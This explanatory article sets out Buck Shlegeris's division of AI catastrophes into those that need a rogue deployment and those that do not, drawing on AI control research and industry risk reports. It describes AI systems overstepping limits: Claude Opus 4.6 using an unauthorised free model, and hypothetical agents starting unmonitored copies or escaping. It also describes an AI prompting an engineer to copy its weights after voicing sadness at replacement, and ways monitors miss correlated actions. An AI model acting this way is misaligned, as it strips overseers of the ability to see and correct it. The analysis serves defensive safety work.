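# Classifying AI catastrophes by whether they require a rogue deployment

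## What is a rogue deployment, and what does the classification sort?

A rogue deployment is a run of an AI model in which the developer's safety measures are absent. The model might be running on the developer's computers without the monitoring that should cover it, or on the computers of someone who stole it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the term in June 2024. He used it to divide possible AI catastrophes into those that involve a rogue deployment and those that happen while all the developer's safety measures are running. The distinction comes from AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from causing a catastrophe even if they try to.

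### Weights, runs and agents

These models are neural networks, which are webs of simple processing units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units, and training adjusts the weights until the network does its job well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result of training is a file containing the weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model, which means giving it an input and having it compute an output.

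The weights themselves contain some protection, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests, though someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Much of the rest comes from content filters, logs and monitors, which are separate programs that the developer runs alongside the model, and the model can run without them. Rogue deployments are possible only because the safeguards can be separated from the weights.

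Deployment means putting a system to its intended use, which can be internal. Release means giving outsiders access to the model, either through an online service or by publishing the weights. A company can therefore deploy a model heavily without releasing it. For example, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased system that the company called Model 2 for coding, generating data and work by agents, and that the company had no plans to offer it to customers.

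An agent is a model inside a loop of ordinary software. The software gives the model a task, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and repeats until the task is done. Shlegeris later described the usual arrangement in *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*. One computer holds the weights and computes the replies, another keeps track of the agent's progress and passes on its commands, and a third executes them. So "the machine the AI is running on" is ambiguous. When an agent edits files on a customer's laptop, its weights are stored elsewhere, whereas an agent doing AI research inside the company may be working on machines that hold its weights.

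AI companies now use many agents to build the next generation of AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' published figures. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and by November its model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August. By November the figure was 5.7. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

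The motive is largely competitive. A research process moves only as fast as its slowest stage, which is increasingly a person. Anthropic has reported that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Companies also have an incentive to keep their best systems in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), some applications are too valuable or too risky to offer to outsiders, such as automating AI research, which several companies are pursuing. Agents doing this work need deep access to internal systems, much as employees do, so Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) likens controlling them to guarding against insider threats.

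Nobody could read everything that tens of thousands of agents do, so other AI models do most of the reading. In one common scheme, trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the developer has more reason to trust reviews the stronger model's work and flags anything that seems suspicious. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and Pistillo and colleagues put the number that people then review at about 50. A sanctioned deployment, one that the developer has authorised and that runs "with all safety measures in place", is therefore monitored mostly by software.

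### The definition and its parts

Shlegeris (2024), in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, begins with a developer who has built a powerful model and has defined a catastrophe, meaning a failure that must not happen even once. The classification applies only if the model, with no safety measures, would pose a substantial risk of causing that catastrophe. This excludes weaker systems, such as an old chatbot run without a monitor, whose developers can argue that the model could not cause the catastrophe even if it tried.

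The developer has also put safety measures in place, which Shlegeris defines as interventions that apply to all deployments of the model, for every user, including the company's own staff. Examples include monitoring and protecting the weights against theft. A rogue deployment is any deployment in which these measures are absent.

Two features of this wording are easy to miss. The first is that it contains nothing about intent. An employee who skips a safety step out of laziness creates a rogue deployment just as a spy does, and companies do take the innocent version seriously. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in 2026, the company described controls it was building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, builds its own definition around human knowledge and permission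 instead, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.)

The other is the word "all". The definition assumes that a standard set of safeguards covers every run, because otherwise there would be no baseline for a run to depart from. Real companies come close to this but don't quite reach it. According to the same account, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, but not all.

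Shlegeris also narrows the word "catastrophe". People who work on AI risk often use it for a model's escape from the datacentre, and he sometimes does too, but here he excludes escape and reserves the word for the end result that the developer finds unacceptable, such as a war, or an AI or some other adversary amassing power. Without this restriction, the classification would have no content. If escape counted as a catastrophe, every rogue deployment that began with an escape would be one by definition, and nobody could usefully ask whether catastrophes require rogue deployments.

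He also describes this idea with a second pair of terms. A terminal catastrophe is the end state that the developer wanted to avoid. An instrumental catastrophe is an earlier event that takes the situation out of the developer's control, so that a terminal catastrophe becomes likely and much harder to prevent. His central example of an instrumental catastrophe is the start of a rogue deployment, but there could be others, so "instrumental catastrophe" and "rogue deployment" do not mean quite the same thing.

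### Two routes to the same harm

Shlegeris divides catastrophes into two classes. In a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, all the safety measures are in place the whole time, but nobody notices or prevents what is happening until it is too late. In a catastrophe with a rogue deployment, something first goes wrong while the safety measures are in place, perhaps a failure of security or control, that allows a rogue deployment to begin. The rogue deployment then causes the catastrophe.

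In both classes, safeguards are running at the outset and then fail. Without a rogue deployment, every step toward the catastrophe has to get past them, whereas a rogue deployment only has to get past them to start, because the remaining steps happen where no safeguards apply.

Suppose an AI model causes two neighbouring countries to go to war over a misunderstanding. The model is a scheming AI, meaning that it secretly pursues aims its developer would reject, and a war would serve those aims.

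In one version of the story, a foreign ministry uses the model to translate messages from the other country. For two years the model picks the more hostile translation wherever the original wording allows it. A monitor reads every translation and human linguists check a sample, but each translation is defensible on its own. The ministry slowly comes to expect an attack, and its government strikes first. Every copy of the model runs under the developer's full safeguards the whole time.

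In the other version, the model is writing software inside the company that built it, and the ministry never uses it. A security failure lets the model start another copy of itself on the company's machines, and no monitor covers that copy. Over the following weeks, the copy breaks into both governments' mail systems and forges messages between them. The same government then strikes first in the same war. A working monitor would very probably have flagged the first forgery.

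The terminal catastrophe is the same in both stories. Only the story of the forged messages contains an instrumental catastrophe of the kind Shlegeris has in mind, which happened when the unmonitored copy started. For weeks afterward, the company might still have found the copy and shut it down. The story of the slanted translations instead has a long series of small acts, and the safeguards had a chance to work at each one.

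The scheme sorts catastrophes by the route they take, regardless of who causes them. A person could replace the scheming model in either story without changing its class. An official who wanted the war could coax slanted translations out of a model that had no aims of its own, and there would still be no rogue deployment. An employee of the developer, or a hacker who had got into its network, could start the unmonitored copy and order the forgeries, and that would still be a rogue deployment.

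*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* includes a table that sorts catastrophes by route and by three kinds of attacker: scheming AIs, insiders at the company and attackers from outside. With the safeguards running, a scheming AI might slowly sabotage the company's safety research, while an outsider might trick the model into giving advice on biological weapons, which is what people usually mean by misuse. In a rogue deployment, an insider might set up a private copy of the model and remove its safety training, or an outsider might steal the weights. Shlegeris expects insiders to have little advantage over outsiders while the safeguards stay on, apart from any extra privileges the company gives them. He also allows for attackers working together, since a spy inside the company would very likely work with attackers outside it.

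The classification therefore differs from the familiar division of AI risk into misuse by people and misbehaviour by the AI, since both kinds of risk can occur with and without a rogue deployment. As a result, a developer can apply it without first determining whether its own model is trustworthy, which no developer can yet do reliably.

### Where the idea came from

Shlegeris wrote that the ideas "aren't very original to me" and that many of the examples came from other people. The main idea already appears in his earlier post, *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter*, which other writing on the subject had linked to by June 2022. Root access is unrestricted administrative control of a computer system. In that post, he credits the researcher Carl Shulman with one detail of the example.

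In the earlier post, Shlegeris thought that a catastrophic act by an AI would typically consist of gaining full control of the datacentre where it runs, at a stage when the AI is useful but still needs people. This is much more modest than the common picture of an AI that, for example, invents a new technology and destroys its opponents with it. He called taking over the datacentre zero-sum, meaning that it creates nothing and only transfers control over things that already exist. In his scenario, the people in charge go on working, unaware that they no longer see what is really happening, while the AI grows more powerful through many later actions. It becomes openly aggressive only at the end, after a month.

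In the earlier post, the catastrophic action is the seizure of the datacentre itself, because it is unacceptable even if it happens very rarely. By 2024 he was calling the seizure an instrumental catastrophe and using "catastrophe" alone for the harm that follows. He also came to wish he had named escape from the datacentre alongside control of it. The broader idea of a rogue deployment covers both, since it depends on whether the safeguards are present, not on where the model is running.

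The industry has since begun using the term in its own risk assessments. In April 2026 Anthropic examined "persistent rogue internal deployment" as one of several pathways to harm in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. A month later METR published a pilot assessment of rogue deployment risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had given it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents inside these companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

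## Why should it matter whether a catastrophe needs a rogue deployment?

The classification would be of little use if a scheming AI could cause a catastrophe just as easily with the safeguards running as without them. Shlegeris thinks it could not, because the two routes give the developer very different numbers of chances to notice. He made the case in the Redwood Research post that introduced the term, and it comes down to five premises:

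1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI has to take either a few wildly superhuman actions or a great many ordinary ones.
2. Early transformative models, meaning the first ones able to reshape the world economy, will not be wildly more creative or intelligent than people, so they will need the many ordinary actions.
3. While the safeguards are running, each of those actions gives the developer a chance to catch the AI.
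4. Starting a rogue deployment may take only a few actions, none of them brilliant.
5. Once a rogue deployment is running, most of the chances to catch the AI are gone.

If all five are true, a scheming AI should usually try for a rogue deployment first, and the developer should work hardest on preventing one. Shlegeris hedges this conclusion. For scheming AIs that write software and develop models inside an AI company, he thinks the best strategy for causing a catastrophe is "quite likely" to involve a rogue deployment.

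### Why a catastrophe is hard and a launch is easy

To gain global power, an AI would have to do something like acquire great wealth, build weapons or win mass influence, all of which people find very difficult. Other people already hold most of the money and weapons and will defend them. An AI about as able as a talented person would have to work through these obstacles step by step, leaving a trail of payments, messages and commands. Only an AI far beyond human ability might find a shortcut around them.

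Starting an unmonitored copy of a model is a much smaller job, because the company has already done the hard work of training the model and buying the chips. If a model has direct access to its own weights and to the chips that run them, Shlegeris thought twenty lines of simple code might be enough to start a rogue deployment with "a serious chance of leading to catastrophe". He doubted that a simple scheme such as trusted monitoring would let a company confidently rule this out when its AIs had that access and plenty of computing power. He also did not know how much it would cost to monitor all internal use carefully enough.

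The assessment summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some support to the premise that an AI could easily launch a rogue deployment. But METR doubted that the agents could make one robust, and an unmonitored copy is of little use to a scheming AI if the company soon finds it. The evidence is therefore weaker for the premise that the company has no chance of catching the AI after the launch.

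### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers makes the argument easier to test, though nobody knows the true ones. Suppose the safeguards have a 0.1% chance of catching each bad action, regardless of whether they missed the others. The probability that an AI takes *n* bad actions without the developer noticing any of them is then 0.999ⁿ.

The AI's chance of going unnoticed is about 98% over 20 actions and about 0.005%, or roughly one in 20,000, over 10,000 actions. It falls below 50% at the 693rd action. So a monitor that almost never notices any given action would still stop almost every plan that needed 10,000 actions, but would miss almost every rogue deployment that took only 20 to launch.

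Better monitoring helps with both, but it has to be far more sensitive to catch a short launch. To have a 99% chance of catching a launch of 20 actions, the developer would need about a 21% chance of catching each action. For the plan of 10,000 actions, a 0.046% chance per action would be enough.

Suppose the AI combines the two, taking 20 actions under the safeguards to start a rogue deployment and then 10,000 more inside it. If nobody can detect anything after the launch, the AI's chance of avoiding detection is still 98%. If the company's chance of catching each later action is a hundredth of what it was before the launch, perhaps because someone might wonder why certain chips are busy, the AI's chance falls to 89%. If it is a tenth, the AI's chance falls to 36%. A rogue deployment helps the AI only to the extent that it makes detection less likely, which is why METR's doubts about robustness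 matter so much.

The calculation also assumes that catching an attacker once is enough to stop the attack. In practice, a monitor may flag an action that nobody reviews, as happens with nearly all the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag. For some uses, the developer may have promised not to look at all. Shlegeris lists two ways his view could be wrong, and one is that a company that gives its customers strong privacy guarantees might be unable to stop an attacker from trying different ways around the model's safety training until one works. Failed attempts would have no consequences for the attacker. He suggests that preventing this might require limits on such guarantees or strict checks on who the customers are.

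Counting actions can also understate the developer's chances to prevent harm, because one action can give it several. A comment on a later Redwood Research post about ranking threats gives the example of dangerously insecure code that rarely runs. The model writes it once, but the company can find the flaw at any time before the code does harm. The number of actions is only a rough guide to what matters, which is how many real opportunities somebody has to notice and act.

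### What happens when the safeguards keep missing the same thing

The most doubtful assumption in the calculation is that each action has an independent chance of being caught. In the story of the slanted translations, the monitor and the human linguists passed each translation because it was defensible on its own. If they cannot tell a hostile choice of words from an honest one in the first message, they probably cannot in the ten-thousandth either. Over 10,000 actions, the developer therefore has something closer to one chance to catch the model than 10,000 separate chances.

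Joe Collman, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, called the classification helpful in the discussion under Shlegeris's post, but warned that nothing guarantees that a catastrophe without a rogue deployment will take many actions (part of the exchange appears in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). He also thought it unclear whether a developer with a robust way of preventing rogue deployments would have good odds of catching suspicious behaviour. He expected there to be strategies for which the failures to notice are strongly correlated over many actions. He wrote that a rogue deployment is one such strategy, and that he would be surprised if it were the only one.

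A rogue deployment can be seen as an extreme case of correlated failure, because a single event leaves the developer unable to see any of what follows. Another strategy might have much the same effect while every safeguard is still running, if all its steps share a feature that the safeguards cannot detect.

To include this possibility in the calculation, suppose there is a 5% chance that the safeguards can't detect any of the actions in the AI's strategy, and a 95% chance that they work as before, catching each action with an independent probability of 0.1%. The AI's chance of going unnoticed after n actions is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.999ⁿ. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chance never falls below 5%.

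| Bad actions needed | Chance of going unnoticed if detections are independent | Chance of going unnoticed with a 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 5% |

The blind spot barely changes the short launch's chance of going unnoticed, but it makes the plan of 10,000 actions about 1,100 times more likely to go unnoticed. However many actions the plan needs, its chance of going unnoticed never falls below 5%, which is high for something that, by Shlegeris's definition, the developer does not want to happen even once.

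The argument from the number of actions is weaker after this change, but it still holds. When detections were independent, the short launch was about 20,000 times as likely as the long plan to go unnoticed. With a 5% chance of a blind spot, it is about 20 times as likely, and with a 50% chance, about twice as likely. Even in the 5% case, a scheming AI that did not know whether the safeguards had a blind spot would have good reason to prefer the launch, since the long plan would carry a 95% risk of discovery. Collman similarly expected that compromised safeguards would, by default, lead to a catastrophe through a rogue deployment.

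Shlegeris's view is also closer to Collman's than the simple calculation suggests. His examples of how a catastrophe might happen while safeguards are running include a single trick that makes a monitor approve everything, which is a correlated failure. Neither of them settles how likely such failures are. A developer cannot find out by counting how many actions its monitor reads. Running more copies of the same monitor would not reduce the risk much, because the copies would tend to miss the same things. A second safeguard reduces the risk of a blind spot only if it fails for different reasons from the first.

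### Whether ruling out rogue deployments would be enough

A stronger version of the argument would turn the classification into a recipe for safety. Vivek Hebbar, one of the people Shlegeris thanks for comments on the post, wrote it out in four steps, which appear in *All of Vivek Hebbar's Comments + Replies*. The "scaffolds" in it are the ordinary software that turns a model into an agent. In paraphrase, the steps are:

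1. Catastrophes require a very large amount of intellectual work, or work of very high quality, perhaps beyond what people can do.
2. AIs do this work either in approved scaffolds or in rogue deployments.
3. So the only route to disaster that is easy by default goes through a rogue deployment.
4. So if we rule out rogue deployments, and also rule out very difficult malicious work in approved scaffolds, we are safe.

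Hebbar wrote that this division seems most useful if the argument succeeds, but he did not think it always does. He accepted the argument for most catastrophes that an AI could cause with only an outsider's abilities, such as ordering the materials for a pandemic, because malicious people have those abilities too and do not regularly cause such catastrophes. This is decent evidence that such catastrophes are hard for people to cause, but weaker evidence that they would be hard for an AI that can work faster and in many copies.

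Hebbar rejected the first step for an AI with insider privileges, and for plans in which later AIs do the difficult work, as when a model sabotages its successor's training. Such a plan might need little effort from the first model and no rogue deployment. He allowed that someone could argue separately that these routes are also hard, but he saw no general reason why they should be.

Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, replied that the division would be more useful if the argument succeeded, but was "quite useful even without this". He pointed out that Shlegeris had not made the four-step argument and that the post discusses subtle manipulation, which Greenblatt considered a reasonably plausible threat.

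The reply is right about what Shlegeris claimed. His premises are about where a developer will have many chances to catch an AI and where it will have few. They can guide the choice of safeguards without implying that preventing rogue deployments is enough to prevent catastrophes. Hebbar's third step also depends on an unstated assumption that difficult malicious work in an approved scaffold is hard to hide. Collman's objection applies to this assumption.

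Hebbar's exceptions also weaken Shlegeris's version somewhat. The first premise is that a catastrophe would take either a few wildly superhuman actions or many ordinary ones, but an insider might sometimes need only a few ordinary ones. Shlegeris listed this as the other way he could be wrong. He knew of no compelling argument that AIs could cause a catastrophe in a few actions, and the best he had heard was that they could sabotage their successors.

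Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (March 2025) calls a failure concentrated if a small number of bad actions can cause it. Most breaches of a company's internal security are concentrated, while most other threats require an AI to behave badly many times. The post allows two exceptions. A few acts of sabotage could sometimes ruin a critical piece of work, and an AI might sometimes be running a sensitive and extremely urgent operation, such as a battle fought with robots or a cyberattack in progress.

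According to the post, critical work is rare and should be fairly easy for a company to identify, so people can review it more closely, whereas a security breach could happen during routine work. If that is correct, the exceptions weaken the argument only slightly, because the developer would know where to look. But the developer has to recognise in advance which work is critical, which must be harder at a company where AI writes most of the new code.

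### How much depends on the models' abilities

Shlegeris restricts the argument to AIs that are "not wildly more creative and intelligent than humans". In *AI Control*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he says his work is aimed at AIs just capable enough to make the best human experts obsolete. He puts little effort into AIs that could only make the labour of AI research ten times faster, because he does not find them very frightening. He also says the work he is proposing "basically doesn't help at all" with systems that have a million times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) than the ones he targets.

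By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so AI was no longer below human level in every respect. But a proof is complete once it is written down, while a plan to gain power also depends on other people's decisions, physical equipment and events the planner cannot foresee. Great skill in mathematics does not remove the steps needed to carry out such a plan. The many-actions premise requires only that AIs are not wildly superhuman at the whole task of causing a catastrophe, including concealing it.

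On that narrower question, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports Shlegeris, though some of it is already old. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, written after Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the AIs of the time as unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic had argued that getting around its monitoring and security seemed to need more care and strategic skill than the model usually showed. Redwood largely agreed, but predicted that these weaknesses would probably soon stop being a barrier. Companies have since released more capable models, so a developer could not safely rely on the April judgement in December.

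The same post reports that models were starting to show signs of being able to launch persistent rogue internal deployments, and were becoming increasingly good at finding exploits, which are ways to take advantage of software flaws. These abilities help an AI launch a rogue deployment, but an AI can become much better at breaking through a company's security while remaining mediocre at running a secret campaign for months. Whether a catastrophe needs a rogue deployment matters most for an AI with this mix of abilities.

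How easily an AI could launch a rogue deployment depends on its access as well as its ability. Even a very clever model would first have to obtain its weights and chips to run them on if it lacked access to them. A company can therefore make a launch easier or harder by changing what its agents can reach. Keeping the deployment hidden afterwards takes more ability. *Prioritizing threats for AI control* estimates that secretly using a large share of a company's chips would take roughly the abilities needed to automate much of AI research. According to the paper, this is most plausible once AIs are already doing most of that research, because people would then know less about what was going on. OpenAI's heavy use of agents in its research is a step in that direction.

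The chance of catching each action also depends as much on the monitor's ability as on that of the model it watches. In trusted monitoring, the monitor may understand less of what it reads as the gap in ability between it and the stronger model grows. That would lower the chance that it catches any one action and raise the chance that it misses all of them for the same reason.

Growth in the number of agents raises a different problem for the argument, because bad actions could happen faster. A company with tens of thousands of agents working at once could see 10,000 bad actions almost immediately, if 10,000 of the agents each took one. The calculation would give the same answer, because it depends only on the number of actions and not on how quickly they happen. But a developer that reviews its agents' work afterwards might discover the plan only when part of it had already succeeded. Steps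 that happen entirely inside a computer network would not take weeks, but many of the steps toward a war or a seizure of power still would, since they depend on how quickly people and institutions respond.

With wildly superhuman AIs, the argument would no longer favour one route so clearly. A few actions might be enough to cause a catastrophe while safeguards were still running. Rogue deployments would also be no harder to start. According to *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, it is clearer that they would be possible with such AIs, at least if the developer's defences were not also superhuman.

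## What forms can a rogue deployment take, and which would be worst?

Rogue deployments differ a good deal in what they could do and in how easily a company could end them, which the argument from the number of actions does not account for. A rogue internal deployment runs on the developer's own computers. A rogue external deployment runs on computers the developer does not control, after people steal the model's weights or the model copies them out itself (self-exfiltration).

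### Inside the company or outside it

An internal rogue deployment starts out among one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, while an escaped model has to find chips elsewhere. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a rogue frontier model would have to take its weights with it or recreate them, and might then need specialised infrastructure and a lot of hardware to run.

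An internal deployment is also close to the company's most important work. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies' internal models often have access to training systems, safety evaluations, security controls and private code. A rogue copy that kept this access could interfere with the next model while the company was still building it, whereas an escaped copy would have to break back in first.

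External deployments may be easier to prevent, though. In his Redwood Research post, Shlegeris suggests that a company could catch weights being copied out by limiting how much data can leave the datacentre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the limit were 10 gigabytes a day (an invented figure), copying the model out would take 100 days. The limit doesn't help against an internal deployment, because the weights never have to leave the datacentre. Some companies also require two people to approve access to the weights. Robert Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who made a video about METR's risk report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI already did this in May 2026 and that Google DeepMind planned to.

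An internal rogue deployment is easier to stop than an external one. The company knows where its datacentre is and can shut it down, at great expense, or even destroy it, but it first has to know that the rogue deployment exists. With an external deployment, the developer may know that the weights have been stolen and still be unable to do anything. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes agents that run entirely on their operator's own hardware, using models that anyone can download. Nobody bills the operator for the model, and no third party can see what the agent is doing. A stolen model on private hardware would be about as hard to monitor.

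An escaped model could also undermine a later pause in AI development, since it would keep working after the developers stopped. A pause might help a company find an internal rogue deployment, though, because its staff would have more time to look.

Some cases mix the two forms. *Rogue internal deployments via external APIs* considers a case in which an agent inside the company calls the version of the model sold to customers, which may have weaker monitoring than the internal version. The paper counts this as internal because neither the weights nor the agent's software leaves the company's computers.

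### Who might start one

AI control researchers worry most about a scheming AI starting a rogue deployment, but an AI would not need a long-term plan to want an unmonitored copy of itself. Wiblin points out that training rewards models for appearing to finish their tasks, and they usually have a limited budget of computing power, so a model might take more just to get a task done. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use a particular older model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Opus noted that the scorer would check only the results, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. The same motive could lead a model to start a rogue deployment of itself, although Opus did not do so here.

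Employees have more varied reasons. Shlegeris mentions personal gain, fanatical terrorism, and senior leaders using the model in a power struggle with colleagues, competitors, regulators or governments. Others might skip a safety step in haste, and something close to this has happened at least once. Anthropic's August 2026 report, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes an instance of agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

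Outside hackers would seem to need an internal deployment only if they broke in and could not get the weights out. They could then run the model where it was and take only its answers. Shlegeris compares this to an attack on a private key, the secret number a computer uses to sign messages. An intruder who cannot copy the key can still use it on the machine that holds it and leave with the signed messages.

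These parties could also start a rogue deployment together. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical lead security engineer, Marcus, who comes to depend on his company's internal AI over three months. The AI expresses sadness that the company will probably replace it, and Marcus decides to copy its weights to his personal server. The AI never accesses the weights, so restrictions on its access would not have prevented the copying.

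| Who starts it | Rogue internal deployment | Rogue external deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A scheming AI | An agent doing AI research starts a copy of itself that no monitor covers | A model copies its own weights to an outside server and runs there |
| An employee | An executive uses an unmonitored copy to plan a campaign against rivals in the company | A spy takes the weights to a foreign government |
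| An outside hacker | An intruder runs the model on the company's chips and takes only the answers | A criminal group steals the weights and runs them on its own machines |
| Several together | An employee sets up an unmonitored copy for an outside hacker to use | An AI persuades an engineer to take its weights out |

Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares employees who secretly work against their company (spies) with AIs that do the same (schemers). It tentatively estimates an 80% chance of spies and a 25% chance of scheming AIs before AIs make human workers obsolete, but considers the AIs more worrying if they are present. On those figures, scheming AIs would have to be a little over three times as harmful as spies to be an equally serious problem.

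The main reason to worry more about the AIs than about human spies is collusion. If one employee in a hundred is a spy, a randomly chosen colleague who reviews a spy's work will be honest about 99% of the time. A second copy of a scheming model may well be scheming too, so a company cannot rely on copies of the same model to check one another. Spies, however, can meet outside work, get help from a government and tamper with hardware. They are also harder to test than a model, which a company can present with the same fake opportunity to misbehave many times, erasing its memory after each attempt. Catching a model once could also reveal a great deal about all its copies, while catching one spy may reveal nothing about the others.

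In 2024 Shlegeris thought that guarding against insiders and outside attackers "might mostly suffice" for human-level scheming AIs too. In its later comparison, Redwood Research concludes that defences against spies will not be enough, although companies can extend many of them to AIs. The later view seems better supported, because requiring a second reviewer to approve each sensitive action works only if the two reviewers are independent, and copies of one model may not be.

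### From ten chips to a quarter of the datacentre

The amount of computing power a rogue deployment has may matter as much as who started it. Shlegeris describes a range, from a model using chips it was supposed to use for a small training job to one that has compromised the datacentre so thoroughly that it can use most of the chips without anyone noticing. For example, ten GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) running for an hour provide 10 GPU-hours, while a quarter of the GPUs in a 100,000-GPU datacentre running for a day would provide 600,000.

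Shlegeris nevertheless thinks that many plausible catastrophes begin with something like the ten GPUs. In an hour, the AI might be able to take thousands of unrestricted actions, and it could use them all to look for a way to start a longer-lasting rogue deployment.

A made-up example shows why this could work. Suppose each attempt to get a larger foothold has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and, while a monitor is watching, a 1% chance of getting the AI caught. A monitored AI that keeps trying will succeed before it is caught only about 9% of the time. An AI that can make 2,000 unmonitored attempts will succeed about 86% of the time, since the chance that all of them fail is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. A short gap in monitoring can therefore help an AI much more through the attempts it allows than through the computing power it provides.

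The 86% depends on the attempts being independent, just as the earlier calculation depended on independent detections. If the company's systems have no flaw that the AI can find, 2,000 attempts are no better than 20. The company could also still detect an AI outside the agent monitoring system through network monitoring, billing records and machine logs.

METR's evidence, gathered in early 2026, is mostly about the bottom of the range. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic for three weeks to play a hostile Claude, found that an agent might be able to obtain enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. According to Wiblin, Rein expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most, and to be able to undo most of the damage. Rein also put together 16 effective plans of attack and 16 ineffective ones, and Anthropic's best internal models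 could barely tell them apart. This is some evidence against a rapid climb from one copy to thousands, because an AI that cannot recognise a good plan will waste many of its attempts. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so these results are weaker evidence about the models of December 2026.

A large rogue deployment might not have to grow out of a small one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that gives an AI the broad mission of improving AI research. The AI cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers trust it with harder projects, more resources and more autonomy. Then ethics reviews and legal questions slow it down, and some people try to change its goal. It concludes that it needs more power, that it is justified in getting around human oversight, and that it has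 to protect its mission from interference. Each time it quietly works around a rule and succeeds, it becomes more likely to do so again.

Stix and colleagues suggest that such an AI might, among other things, make hidden copies of itself, take full control of the datacentres where agents run and sabotage safety research. In Shlegeris's terms, the rogue deployment would begin with the first hidden copy that ran without safeguards. By then the company would already have given the AI much of the computing power and authority it needed, for reasons that seemed good at the time. Stix and colleagues assume that the company lacks sufficient detection, monitoring and control, so their scenario illustrates what those measures are meant to prevent and is not evidence that they would fail.

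### Greenblatt's case for fearing the internal kind more

Ryan Greenblatt argued in a March 2025 Redwood Research post that a severe rogue internal deployment would be substantially worse than self-exfiltration. By severe, he means that the AI can use a large share of the company's chips and tamper with any program running on them. He gives the example of an AI that secretly uses 25% of the company's computing power. He says such an AI would have "de facto control over the core operations of the AI company".

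With that much computing power, the AI could develop new biological weapons, prepare cyberattacks or do its own AI research. It could also tamper with the company's alignment research (work on making AIs pursue the aims their developers intend) and with attempts to align the next model, while the company went on trusting results that the AI had chosen. An escaped model, by contrast, would probably have so little computing power that other organisations with similar models would soon overtake it, and it would have no special access to the company.

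Greenblatt compares the most severe internal deployment with a typical escape, and the ranking could well be different at a smaller scale. If a company finds a single unmonitored copy after a week and undoes what it did, the lasting harm is probably smaller than if the weights had escaped for good. His argument therefore gives a company reason to fear small internal deployments mainly because they might grow.

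He also doubts whether the severe kind is feasible, calling this "quite unclear" for deployments run by an AI or by a person. People should notice if a quarter of their chips are doing something else, so he thinks the severe kind is most plausible once AIs do most AI research. AIs might also work so quickly and coordinate so well that people's checks could not keep up.

By August 2026 that condition was partly met. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. But it was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose how much computing power their agents can allocate without human approval. That figure would also help outsiders judge how large a rogue deployment could become before it looked unusual.

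If developers were probably going to pause for more than five years, Greenblatt might rank preventing self-exfiltration above getting useful work out of AIs. He otherwise considers useful work more important, and he does not say that preventing self-exfiltration would overtake preventing rogue internal deployments. An escaped model could make such a pause unworkable. It could also be lethal if attack is much easier than defence, or if people spend too little on defence. It could get chips by allying with a government that had plenty of them but had failed to steal the model. Escape would matter less if many groups already had the weights.

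Shlegeris reaffirmed in a later comment on his post that, for companies using possibly misaligned agents internally, rogue internal deployments are probably more important to think about than self-exfiltration. He originally thought so mostly because he expected simple measures to prevent the weights from leaving the company. Anthropic argues in its August report that it would catch both a persistent rogue internal deployment and an escape. Mowshowitz thinks it probably would catch an internal deployment large enough to meet its demanding definition, but he is not convinced that it could reliably stop future models from escaping. If he is right, a company has less reason to treat escape as the lower priority, even if a severe internal deployment would do more harm.

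## How could a catastrophe happen while every safeguard is running?

A company that prevented every rogue deployment could still suffer a catastrophe during the runs it had authorised. In a Redwood Research post, Shlegeris says he expects such a catastrophe to take many actions. He suggests three reasons the safeguards might miss all of them: something persistently fools the monitor, the AI reasons in a form nobody can read, or the AI introduces many slight biases that add up to a disaster.

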